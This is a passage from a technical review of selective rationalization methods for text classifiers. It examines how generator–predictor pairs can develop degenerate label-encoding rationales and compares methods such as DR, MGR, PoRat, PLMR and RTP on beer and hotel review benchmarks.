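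Liu and colleagues expect sharing one encoder between the generator and the predictor to help in two ways. The encoder cannot specialise in poor early rationales, because it must also represent the whole text for the generator. The predictor also cannot learn much faster than the generator, because both tasks update the same weights.

They also try to prove that FR's predictor cannot use meaningless tokens. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the probability of each label unchanged. The argument then assumes a perfectly trained model and runs as follows:

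1. Inserting an uninformative token into a review does not change the prediction, so the generator must select the same words as before.
2. If it selects the same words, the encoder must give each of them the same vector as before.
3. The encoder's state after the uninformative token must therefore equal its state before the token. In effect, the encoder skips it.
4. The predictor uses the same encoder, so it gives the same output for every rationale that contains only uninformative tokens. A comma can then no longer mean "positive".

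The first two steps do not hold in general. Two different selections can lead to the same prediction, so an unchanged prediction does not imply an unchanged mask. The second step can fail because the generator's linear layer reduces each vector to a single score. If that layer uses only the first number in a vector, (2, 0) and (2, 5) get the same score, and the encoder can store the identity of a punctuation mark in the second number, where the predictor's layer can use it. Sharing an encoder may make such codes harder to learn, but the theorem does not rule them out.

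The experiments support FR better than the proof does. On the decorrelated beer reviews, FR had a higher F1 than Liu and colleagues' own runs of RNP: 82.8 against 72.3 for appearance and 73.4 against 58.1 for aroma, but only 67.0 against 65.5 for palate.

### DR: a slower predictor

DR (decoupled rationalization) leaves RNP's networks and loss unchanged and only lowers the predictor's learning rate. Liu and colleagues justify this with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes. It is the smallest L for which

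|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

holds for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them.

Suppose the predictor gives a positive review's rationale a 0.9 probability of being "positive" and a negative review's rationale a probability of 0.1. The outputs differ by 0.8. If the two rationales are 0.5 apart, L must be at least 1.6. If they are only 0.1 apart, L must be at least 8. A predictor with an L of 2 could therefore separate the first pair but not the second. In general, with εᵢ and εⱼ for the errors on the two rationales,

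d(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ≥ (1 − εᵢ − εⱼ) / L

Accurate predictions with a small L thus require rationales that are far apart. Liu and colleagues assume that two rationales more than a certain distance apart are probably both informative, because praise and complaints differ more in meaning than two meaningless fragments do. This assumption leads directly to their theorem that if the predictor is accurate and L is small enough, both rationales are probably informative.

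The repair depends on that assumption, but the evidence for it does not cover codes. Liu and colleagues compared the annotated rationales in hotel reviews with randomly chosen words. They averaged the word vectors of each rationale, averaged the results separately over all positive and all negative reviews, and measured the distance between the two class averages. The distance was much smaller for random words, but averages over random words from many reviews will be similar for any two classes. A generator with a punctuation code does not select at random. If it always picks a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones, the class averages are the vectors of these two marks, and the experiment did not measure the distance between them.

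The second part of the argument links L to the learning rate. During training, the product of L and the distance between rationales has to grow for the errors to shrink. Liu and colleagues expect this growth to come mostly from better rationales if the predictor learns slowly and the generator learns quickly. In the first version of the paper, they also claimed that the product cannot exceed 1, so a gain in distance would leave less room for L. This was a mistake because the inequality sets only a minimum for the product, and they dropped the step in a later revision. Without it, the argument gives a reason to expect L to grow more slowly but doesn't guarantee it.

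As expected, with the generator's learning rate fixed at 0.0001, their estimate of L grew explosively when the predictor learned faster than the generator and stayed much lower when the predictor learned more slowly. *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) offers some theoretical support by proving that suitable schedules for lowering the learning rate over time keep the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network bounded with high probability. The proof does not apply directly to DR's predictor, which is a recurrent network trained with Adam.

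A separate experiment tested the role of L without touching the learning rates. Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, which caps how much a layer can stretch its input, to the last layer of RNP's predictor:

| Aspect | RNP: F1 | With spectral normalisation: F1 | DR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 73.2 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Aroma | 64.9 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| Palate | 61.5 | 63.9 | 67.4 |

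Capping the layer gave about a third of DR's improvement and lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.4 points, whereas DR's accuracy was slightly higher than RNP's. Capping the whole predictor might have helped more. But a slow predictor may also help in a simpler way, unrelated to L, by letting the generator try more selections before the predictor has specialised in any of them.

DR sets the predictor's learning rate by multiplying the generator's rate by the share of tokens selected. If the generator selects 15% of a text, the predictor learns at 15% of the generator's rate. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic, and their tests suggest that the exact ratio matters little. They trained RNP on the three beer aspects with five generator rates, and compared a predictor learning at the generator's rate with predictors learning at 1/5, 1/10 and 1/15 of it. The slower predictor had a better F1 in 43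 of 45 comparisons and was 0.4 points behind in the other two.

However, the appearance score of 84.5 is higher than the best score for that aspect in the tests with different ratios, which was 80.4. A ratio of 1/5, close to what DR's rule gives for appearance, produced only 77.3. Other settings, or luck, must account for the seven-point difference between that result and 84.5.

DR also did well in the test where the generator starts out signalling the label by whether it selects the first word. The table shows F1 on palate. Its first column gives roughly how often the selection of the first word matched the label when joint training began.

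| Match at the start | RNP | FR | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66–69% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| 70–71% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| 75–76% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 59.7 |

This is the most direct evidence that a single generator can abandon a code. A slow predictor takes longer to learn what the first word means, so the generator gains little from the code at first and has time to find something better.

### Noise injection: spoiling the signal

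Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary during training, before the rationale reaches the predictor. If a generator relies on a comma, the predictor often doesn't receive it.

The noise mostly hits unimportant words, which they identify by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. For a word with score wᵢ in a text of |d| words, the probability of replacement is

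pᵢ = p · |d| · (w_max − wᵢ) / Σ(w_max − w)

where w_max is the highest score in the text and p sets the overall amount of noise. Take a text of four words with scores 0, 1, 2 and 5, and let p be 0.3. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.3. The replacements are also mostly unimportant words, so that the noise does not introduce false evidence.

Suppose a generator signals the label perfectly with punctuation and the noise replaces half of the marks. The predictor has to guess whenever the mark is missing, so the lowest possible cross-entropy rises from zero to 0.35. If the noise replaces an equally reliable opinion word only 10% of the time, the minimum rises to 0.07, so the generator does better with the opinion word.

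The method should also work against the heading "appearance", which has a low TF-IDF score because it occurs in so many beer reviews. It is less suited to codes based on position, because a random word in the first position still shows that the generator selected that position. TF-IDF also measures rarity rather than relevance, so common opinion words such as "good" can have low scores, while a brewery's name can have a high one.

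Storek and colleagues built the method into a version of A2R with larger, pretrained networks and averaged their results over five random seeds. Noise raised F1 by up to 21% relative to their baseline. BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn from research use, so they used film reviews and two other datasets, and their scores cannot be compared with those of FR, DR or MGR.

### Guidance from the full text

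DMR and G-RAT give the generator or predictor extra guidance during training. In DMR, the predictor has to match the full-text outputs of a teacher trained on full texts, as Liu and colleagues describe. G-RAT adds a guidance module that steers the generator's selections. According to Zhao and colleagues, AGR steers them with another network, which is based on causal reasoning and trained by reinforcement learning.

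MCD (minimum conditional dependence) changes the criterion for a good rationale. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) train the generator so that, once the rationale is known, the unselected text adds as little information as possible about the label. This helps against spurious correlation. Praise for a beer's appearance helps to predict the aroma rating when it is the only text available, but it adds little once the sentence about aroma is known, so the generator is less likely to select it.

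### PoRat: freezing each network in turn

Zhao and colleagues propose PoRat, which interrupts normal training at regular intervals with three updates. The first updates only the predictor, the second only the generator, and the third both. This is meant to make a generator that has stopped exploring start exploring again.

They explain the lack of exploration with the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

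A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of taking action a in state s is Q − V, where Q is the expected return after taking that action and V is the expected return from that state overall. A policy gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. According to the paper's Theorem 1, any error in the predictor's assessment of a rationale makes the advantage zero, so the generator gets no gradient and stops exploring.

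The theorem does not follow from the paper's formula for the advantage, Q\* − V\* + ε, where Q\* and V\* are the correct values and ε is the predictor's error. If Q\* and V\* are equal, the advantage is ε, which is not zero. The advantage is zero only if ε exactly cancels the difference between Q\* and V\*.

Zhao and colleagues also set Q equal to the value of the next state, which turns the advantage into the change in loss from one update to the next. That change is close to zero whenever training levels off, including at the best solution. In their toy example, they treat the advantages of a good rationale (−0.6) and three bad ones (0.3, 0.1 and −0.1) as all roughly zero. A zero advantage therefore cannot explain why a generator stays with a bad rationale rather than a good one.

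The payoff game from the analysis of interlocking gives a different explanation for a stuck generator. Suppose the predictor fits the worse sentence, X₂, and the generator selects X₂ 99% of the time. The payoff is −2 for X₂ and −10 for X₁, so the average is 0.99·(−2) + 0.01·(−10) = −2.08. The advantage of X₁ is −10 + 2.08 = −7.92, and that of X₂ is 0.08. Advantages always add up to zero when weighted by how often the generator makes each choice, but the advantage of the better sentence, X₁, is far from zero. Whenever the generator selects X₁, the predictor's poor fit to that sentence gives a low payoff and the update makes the choice less likely, so the generator stops exploring.

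Freezing one network does not remove this penalty. The pair is close to the worse Nash equilibrium, where neither network gains by changing alone, and freezing one only lets the other change alone. Zhao and colleagues represent freezing the predictor by setting its value to zero, which makes the advantage formally non-zero, but a frozen predictor still returns the same poor loss for X₁.

Alternating updates could still help before the networks reach an equilibrium, since the order and speed of their steps can determine which equilibrium they reach. The theory is also only loosely connected to the experiments because Zhao and colleagues train with the Gumbel-softmax, which passes gradients through the predictor and does not compute an advantage.

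PoRat nevertheless performs well. On correlated palate reviews with about 20% of the text selected, it raised AGR's F1 from 53.5 to 61.6. Intervening on the predictor alone raised it to 58.0, a little over half of the gain. Results were similar whether the interventions were 1 to 10 steps apart or 20 to 200. If the interventions rescued a stuck generator, one would expect 200 times as many of them to make more of a difference.

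Some of PoRat's other leads depend on the length of the rationales. For appearance at the shortest setting, PoRat had an F1 of 68.0 and MCD 63.9, but PoRat selected 13.9% of the text and MCD only 9.5%. Annotators marked 18.5%, so the highest possible F1 was about 86 for PoRat and 68 for MCD, and MCD came much closer to its limit.

### Replacing the objective

All these methods still reward a rationale for predicting the label. In information theory, this is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng et al., 2025) argues that this criterion gives too little reward for completing a rationale.

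Their example is a review with the words "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to show that the reviewer is positive. Suppose the first half raises the predicted probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the cross-entropy by 0.64. Adding the second half raises the probability to 0.99, which lowers the cross-entropy by only another 0.04. Once the generator selects one half, it therefore gets almost no gradient toward selecting the other. They found the same pattern with a trained RNP predictor on aroma reviews, where adding the last of the annotated words to the input barely reduced the loss.

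They instead select words that produce a large internal response in the network, measured by the norm, or length, of the vector that the encoder computes from the rationale. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The weight matrices of a trained network typically respond to only some input directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0 turns the input (1, 0) into a vector of length 3 and the input (0, 1) into a vector of length 0. Similarly, inputs with features that the network has learned tend to produce longer vectors than unfamiliar inputs do.

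The norm does not saturate as a probability does near 1, so the generator can still gain from adding the second half of the sentence. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four text datasets and one graph dataset with three kinds of network, and found that it produced better rationales than MMI and several improved versions of MMI.

The argument for training the generator on the norm concerns incomplete rationales, but the change could also affect codes. Because the norm does not depend on whether the predicted label is right, a generator trained on the norm alone would gain nothing from selecting a comma in one class and a full stop in the other. This removes the reward that makes a code grow. But the norm depends on what the predictor has learned. If the predictor has overfitted to punctuation early in training, punctuation may also produce a large norm, which would reward the generator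 for continuing to select it. The same applies if the predictor has overfitted to praise for the wrong aspect.

### The scores side by side

The next table gives rationale F1 for the beer reviews. The correlated scores are for rationales that select about 20% of the text, and the last column gives F1 for palate after 20 epochs of skewed pre-training. The MGR scores come from Liu and colleagues. The others come from Zhao and colleagues, except for RNP's correlated scores, which are the five-seed averages from the 2024 paper on the MMI criterion.

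| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Appearance, correlated | Aroma, correlated | Palate, correlated | Palate, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 73.2 | 64.9 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 47.0 | 0.6 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | – | – | – | – |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 52.9 |
| DR | 82.0 | 77.2 | 66.0 | – | – | – | 61.0 |
| G-RAT | 84.0 | 76.6 | 65.2 | 82.6 | 68.2 | 47.6 | – |
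| MCD | – | – | – | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 | – |
| AGR | – | – | – | 85.8 | 73.2 | 53.5 | – |
| PoRat | 84.2 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 76.5 | 61.6 | 67.1 |
| MGR | 83.7 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 57.3 | 64.4 |

Different groups tuned these models, not as part of one controlled study, and most of the scores were published without their spread across seeds. On the decorrelated reviews, FR, DR, G-RAT, PoRat and MGR are within about five points of one another on every aspect, and models ranked next to each other often differ by less than one point. MGR's own standard deviations on the correlated reviews, at this length, are between 0.6 and 1.8, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

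The two sets of DR scores show how much a rerun can change results. Zhao and colleagues list 82.0, 77.2 and 66.0, while Liu and colleagues reported 84.5, 77.3 and 67.4. PoRat leads DR by 2.2, 0.8 and 3.0 points with the first set. With the second, PoRat trails by 0.3 points on appearance and leads by 0.7 and 1.6 on the other two.

PoRat also refers to different models in different parts of the table. Zhao and colleagues added their interventions to AGR for the correlated reviews and to DR for the decorrelated ones, so PoRat's scores include whatever those methods contribute. Unlike the other scores, RNP's score in the last column comes from a model that selected whole sentences.

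On the correlated aroma and palate data, FR scores slightly lower than well-tuned RNP. A shared encoder may do little to stop the generator from selecting text about the wrong aspect. Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues may have reported weak FR scores, either copied or from their own runs, as happened with RNP.

### MGR also slows its predictor

With three generators, MGR sets the predictor's learning rate to a third of the slowest generator's. Liu and colleagues say this corrects for adding up several losses, but MGR's loss is already an average. In practice, the lower rate has the same effect as DR.

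MGR and DR also speed up the generator relative to the predictor by similar amounts. On average, MGR's three generators learn six times as fast as the predictor. In DR's runs on beer reviews, the generator selected 18.6%, 15.6% and 13.3% of the text, so DR's rule made it learn 5.4, 6.4 and 7.5 times as fast as the predictor. The generator that MGR keeps after training learns only three times as fast.

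DR and MGR therefore differ mainly in the number of generators, and they score almost the same on the decorrelated reviews. With the scores that each paper reports for its own method, DR is ahead by 0.8 points on all three aspects. The comparison between RNP and DR is also unusually clean, because Liu and colleagues kept everything except the learning rates the same. The table arranges the published scores for appearance, aroma and palate by the two changes:

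| | Predictor as fast as the generator | Slower predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | RNP: 73.2, 64.9, 61.5 | DR: 84.5, 77.3, 67.4 |
| Three generators | not published | MGR: 83.7, 76.5, 66.6 |

Slowing the predictor raises F1 by 11.3, 12.4 and 5.9 points (top row). Adding two generators lowers F1 by 0.8 points on every aspect (right-hand column). This suggests that the slow predictor produces most of MGR's gain on these data and that the extra generators add little.

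That reading could still be wrong, because two remedies can each be sufficient alone and add nothing when combined. Three generators might also reach 83 on appearance with a fast predictor. FR comes close to that score without either change, so there seem to be several ways to reach it, and the sentence-level annotations may limit how much higher any method can score.

The missing experiment, three generators trained with a predictor at their average learning rate, would settle most of this question. All four combinations of generator count and predictor rate would have to be run with the same code, equal tuning and several seeds. If the missing model scored about as low as RNP, the learning rate would be responsible for MGR's gain, and if it scored about as high as MGR, extra generators would be effective on their own. MGR's experiment with equal generator rates cannot replace this test,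 because the paper does not give the predictor's rate.

MGR's predictor trains on three rationales per review, while DR's trains on one. Another useful control would be to draw three masks per review from a single generator, which would show whether the benefit comes from having different generators or just from more varied training data.

MGR's clearest remaining advantage is on palate in the correlated reviews. It scores 61.1 with 10% of the text selected and 57.3 with 20%, higher than every single-generator method except PoRat. At 30%, MGR scores 38.7, behind MCD (42.9), AGR (45.6) and PoRat (46.7). MGR also beats DR after 20 epochs of skewed pre-training (64.4 to 61.0), but DR does better after 10 epochs (68.2 to 64.0) and 15 (66.5 to 60.4).

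Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report DR's scores on the correlated reviews, which would be the most important comparison for spurious correlation. The nearest substitute is a test by Zhao and colleagues on artificial graphs with misleading features. Adding DR's learning rates to an existing method changed its average score from 28.5 to 28.2, well within the variation between runs. A slower predictor gives the generator more time, but if the misleading feature predicts the label, the generator may well find that feature in the extra time.

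## Do degenerate rationales persist with pretrained language models?

Most of the results so far come from small recurrent networks trained on a single set of reviews. A pretrained language model has already learned from a large amount of general text, so it might identify real evidence more easily and rely less on codes. Rationalization researchers have mostly tested BERT, whose standard version has 110 million parameters in 12 transformer layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens.

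In the existing designs, BERT made rationales worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, cite *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) as an earlier report of the problem. They compared rationale F1 on aroma, using beer reviews of up to 120 tokens and selecting about 10% of the text:

| Method | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
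|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| INVRAT | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

A larger GRU helps every method a little, while BERT lowers F1 by 10 to 15 points compared with the one-layer GRU. Differences in tuning may explain some of the gap, because Yuan and colleagues ran the GRU versions themselves but took the BERT scores from the paper that introduced CR, a causal method.

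Liu and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran FR with BERT for their A2I paper. F1 fell from 50.8 with GRUs to 26.4 with BERT for appearance, from 64.2 to 34.8 for aroma, and from 60.2 to 30.9 for palate. However, their BERT runs used CR's settings, which omit the penalty on scattered selections, so the encoder was not the only difference.

### Are these rationales degenerate?

A low F1 can mean a code, text about the wrong aspect, or just a poor selection. Yuan and colleagues tried to count the meaningless rationales directly. They count a "rationalization failure" when the prediction is right, the rationale covers at most a share θ₁ of the words that annotators marked, and at least a share θ₂ of the rationale consists of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. For RNP with BERT, selecting about 20% of each aroma review, the failure rates were:

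| | θ₂ = 0.3 | θ₂ = 0.4 | θ₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 0.2 | 47.7% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| θ₁ = 0.3 | 69.8% | 44.9% | 17.5% |

They report much lower rates with a GRU. But the first column is weak evidence of codes, because ordinary text easily meets its threshold. In the hotel review with the "excellent location", for example, 5 of the 16 tokens (31%) are punctuation marks, prepositions or articles. The last column is better evidence because it counts only rationales in which such tokens make up at least half. By that measure, about one review in six or eight has a largely meaningless rationale and a correct prediction.

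Zhao and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which they used BERT-Tiny, a much smaller version of BERT, in MCD, the method that minimises what the unselected text adds. One variant reached 97.0% accuracy on hotel cleanliness with a rationale F1 of 8.3, while selecting a random 10% of the words would give an F1 of about 9. The model may have used a code, or it may have picked up general praise and complaints, since a guest who is unhappy with the hotel is likely to rate several aspects low.

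### Are BERT's token vectors too similar?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to BERT's last layers, where the tokens have absorbed so much context that their vectors are nearly alike. A generator that scores these vectors then has trouble telling "stale" from a comma. To measure the similarity, they compute the variance of each vector dimension across the tokens of a text and add up the variances. This sum is the trace of the covariance matrix:

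tr(Σ) = Σ_d Var(H_d)

H_d is the list of the tokens' values in dimension d. Three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have a variance of 1 in each dimension and a trace of 2. For (0.9, 1), (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9), the trace is 0.02. On hotel reviews, the trace was much smaller in the last layer than in the others for BERT and two related models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

But the trace also depends on the length of the vectors. Dividing the first three vectors by ten gives a trace of 0.02 as well, but the tokens are as easy to separate as before if the next layer uses larger weights. Yuan and colleagues also show that the tokens' attention patterns converge in the last layers, and this measurement does not depend on vector length. Still, neither measurement shows that similar vectors cause bad selections.

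In a second experiment, on spurious correlation, Yuan and colleagues trained a BERT classifier and a GRU classifier on text about appearance until both did equally well, then tested them on text about aroma and palate. BERT did better on these unfamiliar aspects, which they take as a sign that it strengthens spurious correlations. The result could equally show that BERT recognizes praise and criticism in general. In their example, the reviewer liked the beer's appearance but not its aroma or palate, and only BERT classified all three correctly.

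This ability could both help and hurt rationalization. A predictor that can judge a sentence about aroma after training on appearance should be less likely to get trapped by interlocking, because the generator gets useful feedback when it selects the other sentence. But if the two ratings usually agree, such a predictor also weakens the signal that would move the generator away from the wrong aspect.

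### PLMR: one model cut in two

Yuan and colleagues propose PLMR, which uses the early layers of one pretrained model as the generator and the later layers as the predictor. With BERT, the generator gets seven layers and the predictor five. Selection therefore happens in the middle of the model, where the token vectors still differ from one another.

The last two generator layers also discard tokens in stages. If the final target is 20%, the first layer might keep 60% of the original tokens and the second 20%. The second layer cannot restore tokens that the first discarded, and the tokens it keeps form the rationale. In training, the predictor learns from the full text as well as the rationale, and an extra loss term pushes the error on the rationale below the error on the full text.

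The next table compares PLMR's F1 on the correlated beer reviews with the scores of two methods that use GRUs:

| Sparsity and aspect | MGR | PoRat | PLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, appearance | 65.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| 10%, aroma | 62.8 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| 10%, palate | 61.1 | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| 20%, appearance | 79.8 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| 20%, aroma | 71.9 | 76.5 | 81.9 |
| 20%, palate | 57.3 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
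| 30%, appearance | 71.1 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| 30%, aroma | 60.1 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| 30%, palate | 38.7 | 46.7 | 48.1 |

PLMR beats MGR in seven of the nine settings and PoRat in six, so BERT is clearly usable. But PLMR's advantage over the best small networks is modest, and it loses to both on palate at the two shorter lengths. Larger pretrained models made little difference to the rationales. On appearance at 20%, the large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa were 3.3 to 7.5 points more accurate than the standard ones, but rationale F1 rose only from 87.5 to 89.0 for RoBERTa and from 89.1 to 89.3 for ELECTRA, and fell from 89.0 to 88.3 for BERT.

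On the short reviews, PLMR scored 56.8, 64.0 and 50.2 on the three aspects, while RNP with BERT scored 25.2, 32.0 and 29.7. Without the full-text training, PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the gain comes from the split and the staged selection. Yuan and colleagues also varied the split and got the best F1 with seven generator layers. They see this as support for their explanation, but each layer added to the generator is taken from the predictor, so the test cannot separate the effect of a larger generator from that of a smaller predictor.

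The split may break the guarantee that unselected text cannot affect the prediction. Yuan and colleagues' formula gives the predictor the masked input. But if the later layers receive the generator's vectors for the selected tokens, as the split suggests, those vectors already contain information from the whole review. The vector for a comma could then encode the meaning of "stale", and the predictor could get the label right from a rationale that shows the reader only a comma. *Learn from A Rationalist* avoids this by masking the word vectors before they enter the predictor's first layer.

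### RTP: never train the classifier on rationales

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* removes the step in which a code acquires its meaning. Its method, RTP, uses a single transformer that reads the full text and produces both a label and, for each class, a score between 0 and 1 for every token. Training on one text goes as follows:

1. The model classifies the full text and learns from its error, like any ordinary classifier.
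2. For the correct class, the scores m produce two altered texts, m·x + (1−m)·b and (1−m)·x + m·b. Here x stands for the word vectors and b for the vector of an empty padding token. The first text keeps the high-scoring words and fades out the rest, and the second does the reverse.
3. The same model classifies both. The loss is low if it recognises the class from the first text but not from the second.
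4. This loss changes only how the model assigns scores. It does not teach the model to classify the altered texts.

Selecting a full stop in positive reviews does not raise the scores, because the classifier was trained only on full texts, where full stops occur in both classes. The method in effect makes the earlier check with a full-text classifier part of training, so it shares that check's weakness on texts unlike those the classifier was trained on.

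Each word also raises or lowers the scores of its neighbours, so that the model favours whole phrases. A word with weight w adds w·exp(−d²/σ) to the total of a word d positions away, and a sigmoid function turns each total into a score. If w = 4, σ = 4 and no other word contributes, the word itself scores 0.98, the next word 0.96 and the one after that 0.81.

The researchers tested RTP on film reviews and on scientific abstracts about invasive species. For the abstracts, the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses each one addresses. For F1, each method selected as many tokens as the annotators had marked. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's confidence when its top-scoring words are removed.

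| Method | Films: F1 | Films: compreh. | Abstracts: F1 | Abstracts: compreh. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 31.2 | 0.238 | 22.2 | 0.191 |
| RNP | 50.8 | 0.210 | 27.0 | 0.367 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 46.5 | 0.354 | 28.6 | 0.472 |
| CAR | 37.6 | – | 28.0 | – |
| A2R | 48.6 | 0.320 | 26.4 | 0.338 |
| RTP | 54.4 | 0.851 | 41.6 | 0.697 |
| Trained on human rationales | 62.6 | 0.638 | 50.9 | 0.396 |

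On the abstracts, the older designs select rationales little better than chance, while RTP comes much closer to a model trained on human rationales. On film reviews, RTP's F1 is only 3.6 points higher than RNP's. The comprehensiveness scores favour RTP because its training loss directly lowers the model's confidence when the high-scoring words are removed.

RTP's results also weaken the argument about similar token vectors. RTP computes its scores from a transformer's outputs for each token, and its rationales still match the annotators' fairly well, so how the model learns to select tokens seems to matter at least as much as how distinct their vectors are.

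RTP lacks RNP's guarantee that only the selected words affect the label. It predicts from the full text, so words with low scores can still influence its prediction. Its rationale is a learned estimate of which words mattered, and users need tests to know whether that estimate is right.

### Learning from a larger model's rationales

*Learn from A Rationalist* keeps the generator and predictor but gives a small pair, the student, a larger pair as its teacher. The student's loss combines the usual RNP objective with two terms that penalise differences from the teacher, one for each token's selection probability and one for the predicted label:

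L = α·L_RNP + (1−α)·[λ·KL(selections) + τ²·KL(labels)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student starts with soft selection probabilities and ends with firm yes/no choices. If the teacher's score for selecting a word is 2 points above its score for leaving it out, the selection probability, ignoring random noise, is 0.60 at τ = 5, 0.88 at τ = 1 and almost 1 at τ = 0.1.

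The researchers used BERT on IMDB film reviews and vision transformers on small photographs, with ten runs per model. Students selected about 10% of the words or 15% of the image patches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Student and data | Full input | Selected part, no teacher | Selected part, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Small, IMDB | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini, IMDB | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
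| ViT Small, CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |

Both BERT students did better with a tenth of the words than the same networks did with the full review. A code that passes on the label could explain the difference, but so could teaching alone, since the full-text networks had no teacher.

The study does not report F1 against human rationales. The researchers argue that such scores can penalize a rationale that correctly shows what the model used. If a model predicts cancer from the name of a hospital, a rationale that shows the name is useful even though no doctor would choose it. This objection to F1 is fair, but accuracy is a poor substitute because rationales that merely encode the label can also give perfect accuracy. The researchers acknowledge this risk and expect the teacher to limit the student's ability to develop such a code. This only helps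 if the teacher's own rationales are sound, since a student can copy a teacher's code as easily as its evidence.

### Asking a language model to quote its reasons

A large language model can also answer the question and quote the words that support its answer. Two groups tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on the hotel reviews, both by prompting and after fine-tuning. The table compares its rationale F1 with that of three small trained models.

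| Model | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted (Zhao and colleagues) | 42.8 | 36.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama, prompted (Liu and colleagues) | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned (Zhao and colleagues) | 34.0 | 35.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama, fine-tuned (Liu and colleagues) | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| MGR | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| FR + A2I | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |
| PoRat | 57.8 | 48.2 | 42.2 |

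Zhao and colleagues conclude that their small pair outperforms language models of this size. With Liu and colleagues' prompts, however, the same model scored 9 to 18 points higher and roughly matched the small pairs on service and cleanliness. One reason may be how the length of the rationales was set. Liu and colleagues let the model decide how much to quote because language models are bad at counting. Zhao and colleagues probably fixed the number of selected words, since their precision and recall are almost identical.

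Smaller models did far worse. Prompted Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had F1 scores between 5.6 and 10.0, no better than random selection, although the 3-billion-parameter model classified cleanliness with 91.8% accuracy.

On beer reviews, even the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 15.7, 20.6 and 16.4 when Liu and colleagues prompted it with two examples. Fine-tuning on the labels raised these scores to 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4. In one prompted answer they print, the model was asked to explain the appearance rating but quoted remarks about the balance of styles and the bitter aftertaste, so selecting text about the wrong aspect is a problem for language models too.

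All these Llama models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would select rationales. But even a model that chose better quotations would not have to base its answer on them, because it receives the whole review, whereas the predictor in RNP receives only the rationale. In Liu and colleagues' format, the quotation cannot influence the label because the model writes the label first. Reversing the order would not guarantee that the label depends on the quotation, since the model could still use the rest of the review.

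One could restore it by passing only the quoted words to a separate model that makes the final prediction. If the two models had never trained together, they would have had no chance to learn to use commas as a code. But the first model could still decide on a label and then pick words to match it, which is the disguised code that Zheng and colleagues describe. Puli and colleagues found encoding in explanations written by a language model, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

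Another option is to train a selector after the language model is finished, as *TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does for tables of hospital and network data. It cannot compute gradients through the language model's predictions, so it trains a small classifier to imitate them and then trains the selector to keep the classifier's output unchanged. The language model never adapts to the selector, which removes one way a code can arise, but the selected features explain the language model only to the extent that the classifier imitates it accurately.

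### Several generators with a pretrained encoder

None of these studies trains several cooperating generators. Yuan and colleagues and the paper on RTP both cite MGR but don't include it in their experiments. The closest test is Liu and colleagues' run of A2I with BERT, where the second generator is an attacker. Adding the attacker to FR raised F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 for appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 for aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 for palate. These gains are at least as large as with GRUs at the same length, but they come from a single seed, and the BERT version still scores 24 to 29 points below the GRU version.

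MGR's generators might be less varied with BERT. MGR relies on different random starting weights, but three copies of BERT would start with the same pretrained weights and differ only in their selection layers and learning rates. Sharing one encoder among the generators already lowered MGR's scores with GRUs, sometimes sharply. Three generators and a predictor would also need about 440 million parameters in training, four times as many as PLMR. Much of MGR's gain may come from training the predictor more slowly, which would add no parameters. However, Yuan and colleagues trained the transformer layers of the generator and predictor at the same rate.
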